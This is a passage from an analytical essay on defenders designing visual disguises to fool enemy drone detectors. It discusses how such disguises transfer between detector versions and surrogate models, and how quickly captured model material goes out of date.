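If the test showed that a deception keeps 70 per cent of its effect after one retraining, a disguise that hid 50 vehicles in 100 from version 1 would hide 35 from version 2, so the five-month countermeasure would still be worth having. But a disguise developed on a surrogate would also hide 35 if it achieved 70 per cent of the effect from the start, roughly what Fang and colleagues measured in three of their four cases. The defenders could have begun work on that disguise before they captured anything. If deceptions transfer easily between models, a recovered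 model stays useful for longer, but defenders have less need of it. It has a clear advantage only if its successor resembles it more closely than any surrogate does. That is likely when the builder continues training the old model, and much less likely when the builder switches to a new one.

If a disguise works and defenders put it on many vehicles, the enemy's reconnaissance drones will photograph it, and the detector's builder can add those pictures to the next round of training. A pattern may therefore last longer on a few valuable vehicles than on every truck.

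The other recovered material goes out of date at different rates. Terrain images may be obsolete after one flight, and a builder can change the threshold by editing a single number. The class list probably stays current longest, because it changes only when the builder wants the drone to look for something else. An outdated model is still useful because engineers can add it to the surrogates they use to design the next disguise. It is likely to be the surrogate most similar to the version now flying.
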